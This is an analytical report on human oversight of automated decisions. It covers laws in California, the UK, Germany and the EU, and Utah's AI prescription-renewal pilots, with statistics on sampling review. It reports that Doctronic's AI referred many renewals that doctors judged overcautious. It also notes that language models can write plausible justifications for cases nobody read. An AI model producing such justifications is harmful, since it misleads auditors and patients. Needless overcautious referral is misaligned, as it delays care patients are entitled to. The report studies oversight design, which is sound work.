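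California has a shorter definition in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. A human is involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets this test, a business making a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare must explain its use of the software in advance. Usually, it must also let people opt out or appeal to a human. Much of the data that banks and credit bureaus hold falls outside the state's privacy law, so the rules may have little effect on lending.

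California's rule requires a reviewer to consider "any other relevant information", so one who didn't call a phone number on the file might not count as involved, though a regulator would have to establish that the call was relevant. Under the British draft, a trained reviewer with full authority could look only at the inputs the software had used and still count. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment were in that position, and they followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one.

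An earlier draft of the Californian rules would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped this after businesses objected. Australia has chosen a rule closer to that draft, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). From 10 December 2026, companies there must disclose in their privacy policies any program that is a key factor in a significant decision, even if a human makes the decision. Companies therefore can't avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer, though it only requires disclosure.

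When rights apply only to decisions made without human involvement, companies may overestimate how much their staff contribute. The ICO interviewed 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their software as supporting decisions, when often no person was meaningfully involved.

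This finding casts doubt on the ICO's estimate of how common automated decisions are. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft assessment of the new guidance, cites a survey in which 1 percent of businesses reported making such decisions. The ICO infers that many other systems keep some human involvement. But if employers mislabel recruitment software, businesses in other fields may well have mislabelled their systems in the survey too.

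The British criteria may still change. The ICO closed its consultation in May 2026 and said it would publish final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to apply before 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. Ministers can also declare by regulation that a type of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement, and they could use this power to decide whether batch approvals count.

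### Where the official has no choice

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let a public authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another law permits this and the official would have had no discretion or margin of assessment. Applying this rule doesn't require measuring how hard a reviewer worked.

An official has discretion if the law leaves open what to do once the facts are settled. For example, an authority that finds an illegally built shed may be free to order its demolition or leave it alone. An official has a margin of assessment if the law uses a term such as "suitable" and the courts largely let the authority decide who is suitable. German courts allow this margin for exam marks and for choosing civil servants.

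A permit that the authority must issue to anyone who is 18 and has paid the fee involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The official only checks a birth date and a payment. Parliament can therefore let a computer issue the permit, much as Germany already lets people register cars online without an official handling the case. A police force has a margin of assessment when it decides whether an applicant has the right character to be an officer, so section 35a requires a human to decide, however good the software becomes.

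Gun licences are harder to classify. Under Germany's Weapons Act, an applicant must be "reliable". Someone with a serious conviction in the past ten years is automatically unreliable, which a computer could look up. But an applicant is also unreliable if facts justify expecting them to misuse a weapon, which is a prediction about character.

German courts treat reliability as a question with one correct answer, which they can examine afresh. The official making this prediction therefore has no margin of assessment in the technical sense, so the part of section 35a on discretion and margins of assessment does not reserve the prediction for a human. The main obstacle to a computer deciding is that no law has authorised it. An official also has no discretion about whether an applicant is 18, so the same part of section 35a does not rule out estimating age with a camera.

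Section 35a depends on how much freedom the courts give an official, which doesn't always match how uncertain the facts are. German law partly makes up for this by requiring authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. For example, an applicant whom a computer has confused with someone else can at least tell the authority about the mistake.

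Anyone can apply the German approach before the system goes into use, which is its advantage. A German court can mostly rely on the statute, while a British regulator has to find out how reviewers spent their time. But the German approach binds only public authorities, so it doesn't affect a supermarket selling wine or a bank refusing a loan.

### When discretion is the danger

New York used to give an unrestricted licence to carry a concealed handgun only to people who could show "proper cause". State courts took this to mean a special need for self-protection, greater than other people's. Robert Nash applied after a series of robberies in his neighbourhood. The licensing officer decided that his need wasn't special enough and let him carry a gun only for purposes such as hunting and target shooting.

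In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the requirement was unconstitutional. The majority held that people have a right to carry a gun for self-defence without having to convince an official that they need it more than their neighbours do. It contrasted New York with 43 states where an applicant who meets set conditions generally gets a licence. It had no general objection to those systems, which often require a background check or a safety course, because they seemed to have "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

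An official who can refuse anyone without a good enough reason can also refuse people for bad reasons. Groups of public defenders in New York told the court that most people arrested under the state's gun laws were black or Hispanic, and that many of them had a gun for self-defence. The studies of automated lenders and of judges who overrode risk scores also support this concern.

Standards that leave no room for opinion are the easiest for a computer to apply. Under the German test, a licence that depends on age, a clean record and a training certificate would be a good candidate for full automation, unlike the old "proper cause" licence, which depended on an official's opinion. *Bruen* is not about automation, however, and a state may still have an official read the background check.

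New York responded with a law that requires applicants to have "good moral character", which it defines as the character, temperament and judgement to be trusted with a weapon. Applicants must attend an interview and name four character references. A federal appeals court upheld the character requirement in 2023 and again in 2024, but blocked a requirement that applicants list their social media accounts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

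An American licensing officer can therefore still judge an applicant's character, but only to decide whether the applicant is dangerous. This is hard to judge from an interview. So few applicants intend harm that most of the people an officer refuses on instinct will be harmless. An officer who learns of a recent threat from a character reference has better grounds for refusal, and a court can examine them.

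The Constitution restricts only the government, so *Bruen* gives a customer no right to make a private gun dealer sell.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for a system before anyone uses it. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

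The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its answer, and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. The bank or other company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

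Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a human to approve each loan. A bank might comply by having one team that watches refusal rates and can suspend the model. The Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The two-person rule doesn't apply to a till that compares a customer's face with the photo on her ID.

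The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European borrower's protection against automated refusals comes mainly from the GDPR and consumer credit law.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for relying so much on awareness. People also defer to machines because of how a screen presents the answer or how many cases an employer assigns, and the developer controls only some of this. A warning had little effect in the European experiment. The Act lets developers go further, for example by hiding the score until the loan officer has recorded her own view. But it doesn't require this, so much depends on the technical standards that will fill in the details.

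### Human review as an excuse for bad software

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that they give false reassurance, because they expect people to catch errors that the evidence shows they mostly miss. For example, an agency might overcome objections to an unreliable risk score by promising that an official will make every final decision. When the official misses an error and someone is harmed, the agency can blame the official and keep using the software.

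Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". They add the example of a European proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, that did not cover systems in which a human played a role. This exclusion would have given companies a reason to involve a person whether or not doing so helped.

One answer to the argument about loopholes is that the better laws no longer accept just any human involvement. The Dutch court disregarded Uber's risk team, and under the British rules, decisions are still fully automated if a doctor just clicks through 50 files. Companies have less reason to set up a sham review if it doesn't exempt them from anything. This is a good answer, provided that someone investigates. But the complaint against Uber took about six years, and an applicant who gets a letter from "our lending team"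 has little chance of discovering that nobody read her file.

It is less of an answer to Green's point about ability, because a trained, careful and fully authorised reviewer can still miss errors. The child-welfare studies in Allegheny County and Colorado show that the evidence here is more mixed than he suggests, though he published before some of these results. His remedy also fits them fairly well, since he doesn't want the algorithm to decide alone. He wants an agency to show evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

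This would be slow, and governments would have to decide which systems are important enough to need it. It also suits public agencies better than private sellers, since the public doesn't vote on a supermarket's age checks. A licensing authority could still ask a seller for the same evidence.

### Deciding what the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that adding a person to a machine creates a new system with weaknesses of its own, such as a reviewer who stops paying attention. Lawmakers, they say, often assume that people and machines have complementary strengths, so that combining them gives the best of both. The three want lawmakers to say what the person is supposed to do and to design the job accordingly.

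Several of the nine roles they list apply to a pharmacist who has to approve what a machine recommends. She might be there to catch errors, take over if the software fails, give the patient reasons, treat the patient with respect, slow the process down, or take responsibility. Catching errors requires time and a way to reach the prescriber, while giving reasons requires knowing why the software flagged the prescription. If her only role is to slow things down, what she knows hardly matters, and a compulsory waiting period might be cheaper.

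Legislators can't foresee every job, so a general term such as "meaningful" lets regulators adapt the law to a bank, a hospital or a taxi app. But regulators can't tell whether a human reviewer succeeded unless they know what the reviewer was meant to do. In its draft, the ICO tells companies to give reviewers training and authority without saying whether they are mainly there to correct errors or to hear the customer. The two tasks can require different people at different times.

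A stated purpose can be useful even when staff don't follow it. Staff at the opioid wholesaler Masters Pharmaceutical often ignored their written protocol, but the Drug Enforcement Administration could still compare their files with it.

Treating people with respect also deserves more weight than it gets in accuracy tests. The ICO cites a survey in which 91 percent of British adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. Some presumably fear mistakes, but others may want someone to listen to them even if the answer stays the same. A law can reasonably protect that wish, but it would have to ensure that someone speaks with the customer, rather than let an employee in another building just click "approve".

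### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She says the operator shields the machine and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

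One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They were acting on misleading information from a display that someone else had designed, but early accounts put much of the blame on them.

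A pharmacist could end up in a similar position. If she has two minutes for each prescription and the screen shows "no concerns", she will approve some that she should have refused. A lawyer can then point to her signature, although it was a manager who set the two-minute limit and signed nothing.

But blame isn't always misplaced. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided they had no basis to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She fits Elish's description less well than she first appears to, because her job was to watch the road and investigators found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. Uber also had the power to prevent the death, and investigators faulted it for doing too little to supervise its drivers or keep them from growing complacent, but only the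 driver faced a criminal charge.

Removing the safety driver or the pharmacist would keep them from being blamed unfairly, but it could also leave nobody responsible. It seems better to hold whoever had control responsible, as the Treasury did when it fined an executive at U.S. Bank rather than the investigators. The SCHUFA ruling likewise makes the credit bureau answer for a score that only it can explain. Walgreens' settlement requires the company to check that its pharmacies have enough staff, so a pharmacist who runs out of time can now point to a document that makes the company responsible too.

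## Reducing human review in stages and testing whether it works

A company that wants to employ fewer reviewers can offer to prove first that its software is reliable without them. Utah has run trials of this kind since January 2026 with AI systems that prescribe drugs. At first, a doctor approves every prescription. Later, a doctor checks each one after it has gone to the pharmacy, and eventually doctors check only a sample. Starting with full review makes sense because nobody knows how often a new system is wrong until someone has checked its work. But the state has to decide how many cases doctors should check before it reduces review, and judge whether they would have noticed the mistakes.

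### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, renews prescriptions that a patient's own doctor wrote. Utah law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but the state's AI office can suspend such rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

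The patient creates an account, and an outside company confirms their identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. It also searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

Next, the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. The software then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. A pharmacist who receives a renewal can see that it came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

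The early steps are mostly lookups, such as checking whether a prescription is current. Deciding whether a patient's new dizziness matters requires judgement, which a Surescripts lookup can't provide.

Doctronic may not start a treatment or change a dose. It also may not renew a controlled drug, so the pharmacist's special duty to question opioid prescriptions doesn't apply to its renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of about 190 permitted drugs also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

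That last exclusion is incomplete. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant. The memorandum also proposes that Doctronic have current test results on file before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

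The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic has to measure how often its doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum rate.

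The state later changed the condition for leaving the first phase. Each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions from that group and the AI office has approved the move.

### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

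The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors judged 31 percent of these referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

At these rates, about 720 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a recommended renewal. The first doctor would approve about 655 of them and query 65, and the second would approve about 43 of those 65. The doctors would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary.

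The 97 percent figure is weak evidence, because a second opinion could only raise it. Suppose two doctors each approve 91 percent of renewals and independently query the rest at random. Then 99.2 percent of renewals will get approval from at least one doctor. The second doctor should also have reviewed some of the renewals that the first approved. If that doctor had queried 5 percent of the 655, both doctors would have supported only about 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86 percent.

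In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A useful comparison would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases separately. Here, the second doctor saw only cases chosen because they were contentious, and disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of them. The state now expects companies to publish their disagreement rate alongside a measured rate for pairs of humans, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

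The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a recent fall, the doctor could agree with its decision and both would be wrong.

Doctronic also graded its own disagreements and, after about three months, had rated all the reported ones between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so it shows only that the AI and the doctors together had caused no known serious harm.

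### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and adjust the dose if necessary. The board's chair, family doctor Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

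The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials considered the pilot safe and up to the usual standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

This is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer an objection to the second, in which patients can collect the drug before a doctor has looked at the case. The state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before the second phase began, but didn't specify how safe or how consistent its results had to be.

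Officials did address one criticism, that Doctronic lacked access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have been getting worse or a hospital told her to stop taking one of the drugs. The AI office replied that other prescribers often lack this information too. Pharmacists in Utah, for example, may give out a 30-day emergency refill without asking a doctor. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

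The office decided not to require access to the records, partly because an estimated 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access or offer them a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline both. This keeps the service open to people who have no doctor, but those people may also be more likely to have undetected health problems.

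Agreement rates also don't measure every effect of a renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in for a check-up. A patient who gets blood pressure pills without an appointment may miss a cancer test. Doctronic's agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician.

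In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. In October, a doctor still had to approve each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, and the state doesn't renew such agreements automatically.

### First prescriptions for acne

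On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's goes furthest in one respect, because its AI may prescribe a drug the patient has never had. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The app scores how severe the acne is and chooses from eight creams, gels and similar skin treatments. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

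These compulsory refusals and referrals are called "hard stops". Before human review is reduced, Nolla must miss none of them, and its prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95 percent of the time (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Two doctors check each prescription in the first stage, although HealthDay (2026) mentions only one. HealthDay also gives the number of patients in each stage.

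According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, another company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, with stricter numerical requirements than Nolla's.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Prescribe eight acne treatments |
| Doctor approves in advance | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
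| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Doctor reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A state that sets a required percentage of agreement with the AI has to specify how to count agreement. Doctronic's results would fail Nolla's test if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91 percent) and pass if agreement from either doctor was enough (97 percent). They would fail Legion's test either way. If each of Nolla's two doctors agreed with the AI 96 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would agree with it in about 92 percent of cases, and at least one would agree in 99.8 percent.

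Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. In the first stage, a doctor looks at each case and can refuse it. In the last stage, the doctor's name will still appear, but Nolla may leave up to 90 percent of prescriptions unchecked and Doctronic up to 95 percent. HealthDay reports that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, confirmed that a clinician's name would appear even though no person writes the prescription.

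The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents naming a prescriber as a safeguard, because it means there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". It also says the pilots do not change doctors' licensing standards. But in Doctronic's agreement, the state promises not to enforce its rules on professional conduct against a doctor who relied on the AI, had no direct contact with the patient and acted only as the named prescriber. Nolla's agreement gives similar relief to the company and certain clinicians.

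The promise is fair to the doctor, who could not have prevented an error in a case that never reached them. It also means the state might not discipline the doctor named on the prescription. In the last stage, that doctor usually lacks the information and the opportunity to decide otherwise, so the name alone doesn't make them accountable. A patient could still sue the doctor, who might then take the blame for a system other people designed.

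Doctronic is a better candidate because it controls the software, keeps a log of its decisions and can refuse any renewal. Neither agreement takes away a patient's right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

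The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. With these changes, the company has the information, the power, the records and something to lose. The patient would still have to prove the company was at fault, and American courts have little experience with prescriptions that no clinician wrote.

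### What a run of good results can prove

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. At that rate, a sample of 250 would contain no serious errors about one time in 20. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by *n*, at 95 percent confidence.

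The change to Doctronic's first phase is therefore an improvement. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included only ten who took blood thinners. Ten good results in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent, so blood thinners could have moved to lighter review because of results for allergy pills. How much the new rule helps depends on how the state groups the drugs, since errors with a dangerous drug could still go unnoticed if it were in a large group with safe ones.

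A test that allows some disagreement has a similar weakness, because with so few cases, chance decides many of the results near the passing score. If a doctor agrees with Nolla's AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 89 to 98 percent. A system whose true rate is 93 percent would reach 95 out of 100 about 29 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is 96 percent would fall short about 21 percent of the time.

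The hard-stop condition is stricter, but how much it shows depends on how many patients should trigger a stop. If only five of the first 100 are pregnant or have another excluded condition, the app could catch all five and still have a long-run miss rate as high as 45 percent. After 25 such patients without a miss, that upper limit would fall to 11 percent.

Rare errors are even harder to find once doctors check only a sample. Suppose a company issues 5,000 prescriptions a month, about five of which contain a dangerous error, and doctors check 500. The sample has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one dangerous error. If doctors notice only half the dangerous errors in the prescriptions they check, the chance of finding any that month is about 22 percent. The sample would need about 3,000 prescriptions just to have a 95 percent chance of containing one.

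Doctors can catch more dangerous errors with the same number of reviews by choosing cases according to risk. If 250 of the 5,000 prescriptions are for blood thinners and those produce most of the dangerous errors, doctors can check all 250, plus a random 250 of the others. They should still check some prescriptions that seem safe, because the assumptions about which drugs are dangerous may be wrong.

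An ordinary sample will reveal little about patients who lie to get a drug unless some patients have already tried to do so. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic found possible weaknesses, although the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### When review is worth its cost

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not show whether a doctor should check each case. The earlier break-even rule for reviewers left out how much harm the errors do and what the review costs. Once those count, the value of reviewing one case is

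*p* × *c* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* − *R*

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *H* is the harm that catching it avoids. The reviewer may also overturn a correct answer, which happens with probability *f* and costs *W*. *R* is the cost of the review itself. Review pays if the result is above zero.

The table compares an acne gel with a blood thinner, using invented but plausible figures. A wrongly prescribed gel usually causes redness and wastes a tube. Most wrong renewals of a blood thinner do no harm, but a few put someone in hospital, so the average harm is much greater. Wrongly refusing the blood thinner is also worse, because a patient who runs out could have a stroke.

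| | Acne gel | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is wrong (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Reviewer catches the error (*c*) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | $100 | $20,000 |
| Reviewer overturns a correct answer (*f*) | 3% | 3% |
| Cost of doing so (*W*) | $20 | $200 |
| Cost of the review (*R*) | $10 | $20 |
| Value of reviewing one case | −$9.59 | +$174.12 |

The machine makes as many mistakes with the gel as with the blood thinner, but reviewing the gel loses money. Each review costs $10 and would save only $2 on average, even if the reviewer caught every error. With the blood thinner, review would pay for itself if the reviewer caught just 7 percent of the errors.

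At these costs, reviewing blood thinners is worthwhile unless the machine is wrong less than about once in 385 cases. Getting 250 good results in a row isn't enough to establish an error rate that low, because rates of up to 1.2 percent would still be plausible. It would take about 1,150 in a row.

Early review also measures the error rate, *p*, a benefit the formula leaves out. For the first few hundred acne patients, a $10 review of each case may be worth paying for because the results apply to thousands of later patients. Once the error rate is fairly certain, that benefit shrinks and reviewing a sample of cases is enough.

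Moving the review to after the sale reduces *H*, because some of the harm may already have happened. A doctor who reviews prescriptions weekly can still tell a patient with sore skin to stop using an acne gel, but may find a wrongly renewed blood thinner too late to prevent harm.

*H* also has to include harm to everyone, not just the company's own losses. If a doctor approves 50 cases with one click, *c* is close to zero, so the review is worth almost nothing, however dangerous the product is.

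### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A company can keep *c* from falling by making reviewers record their own answer first. In Utah, a doctor could read the patient's replies and decide whether to renew, refuse or ask for more information before seeing the AI's recommendation. The agreement rate would also be more informative, because the doctor could not simply have followed the AI.

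*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who used these designs followed its bad advice less often than those who simply saw its answer with an explanation, but they also liked the designs less.

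*Who Goes First?* (2022) studied professionals and had a more mixed result. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. The extra step didn't slow them down, but it made them less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

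Answering before seeing the machine's answer therefore makes reviewers more independent without making them better at the task. This order suits reviewers who have information the machine lacks. Reviewers who are less accurate than the machine might do better if they see its answer from the start.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports test whether their baggage screeners are paying attention. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the airport learns of the miss without putting the passenger in danger.

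Planted cases expose reviewers to errors more often and show them which ones they missed. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies for missed rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked, and people kept finding more of the rare targets afterwards.

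The improvement came because people were more willing to report a target, not because they got better at seeing targets, so it is likely to bring more false alarms. In the formula, both *c* and *f* rise. This trade-off is good for blood thinners but poor for acne gel.

Planted tests don't guarantee good results in the field either. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover government testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although they did not hide all of the items in bags. Screeners may become good at recognising the software's pictures without getting much better at finding anything else. Test cases therefore need to change often and resemble the errors that people worry about.

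In a prescribing pilot, the state could invent a patient who takes a blood thinner and mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, halfway through a long answer. The doctor would see the case with a recommendation to renew the prescription. If the doctor approved the renewal, the system would stop it before it reached a pharmacy. If doctors caught 40 of 50 such cases, the state could estimate that they catch between 67 and 89 percent of errors like these, which it couldn't do from an override rate.

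Utah plans to have outside firms stress-test the AI's safeguards, but that won't test the doctors who are supposed to catch its mistakes. Planted cases would test those doctors, whose opinions are currently the main evidence that the software is safe.

### Writing down reasons for a yes as well as a no

Companies often ask reviewers to explain a refusal but not an approval. Approving then takes less work, so tired reviewers will tend to approve. Asking for a reason for either decision removes that difference.

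Medicine offers good evidence that having to write a reason changes what doctors do. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a trial at 47 American clinics to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other illnesses that antibiotics don't cure. In one group, doctors who ordered these drugs had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed that no justification was given. The rate of inappropriate prescriptions fell from 23 to 5 percent in this group and from 24 to 13 percent in clinics that used none of the trial's measures, so the requirement seems to account for about 7 percentage points of the drop.

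In that trial, doctors had to justify their decision only when they prescribed antibiotics, and they prescribed them less. That was the aim, but doctors who had to justify their decision only when they refused an AI's recommendation would presumably refuse less.

As with the notes on opioid orders at Masters Pharmaceutical, a doctor's reason helps only if it gives an auditor a fact to verify, such as "kidney test normal in August". Language models can also write a convincing reason for a case that nobody has read. The company could ask the doctor for the fact and where they found it, so that an auditor could look it up.

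### Auditors the company doesn't choose

Doctronic's doctors have an interest in their employer's success, and the company has an interest in leaving the first phase. People who check their own employer's work tend to give it the benefit of the doubt, though this doesn't mean that anyone misreported the results.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a large experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, and many reports put pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,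 and these factories also reduced their pollution.

In clinics, as in factories, it is hard to rely on evidence about a company from somebody the company pays. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the state for not planning an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and in October it announced a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The Indian result suggests that the state should assign the evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund, even if the companies contribute to it.

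An auditor should check approvals as well as disputed cases, using more information than the first reviewer had. The auditor might choose 100 Doctronic renewals at random, obtain the patients' medical records with their consent, and ask a doctor to decide each case afresh. If the records showed a failing kidney in three patients whose renewals the AI and the company's doctor had both approved, the state could not have detected the problem from the 91 percent agreement rate.

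### When full review should return

The state also needs to know when to increase review. In the pilots that let AI start a new treatment, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to checking every case. Doctronic's agreement also requires the company to report harm it learns of. But a patient who starts bleeding will go to the nearest hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Asking patients a month later, or checking hospital records, would find more of these cases than waiting for complaints.

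Software can also change after the evidence about it was gathered. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. That might well help patients who are waiting for their pills, but some of the newly approved renewals would probably be ones that a doctor should have seen. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher and member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

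Doctronic doesn't need to start the testing over after a minor correction. But if it adds a new group of drugs, replaces the underlying model or makes the model noticeably less cautious, the earlier results come from a different system. Doctors should then go back to approving the affected renewals in advance until there is enough new evidence.
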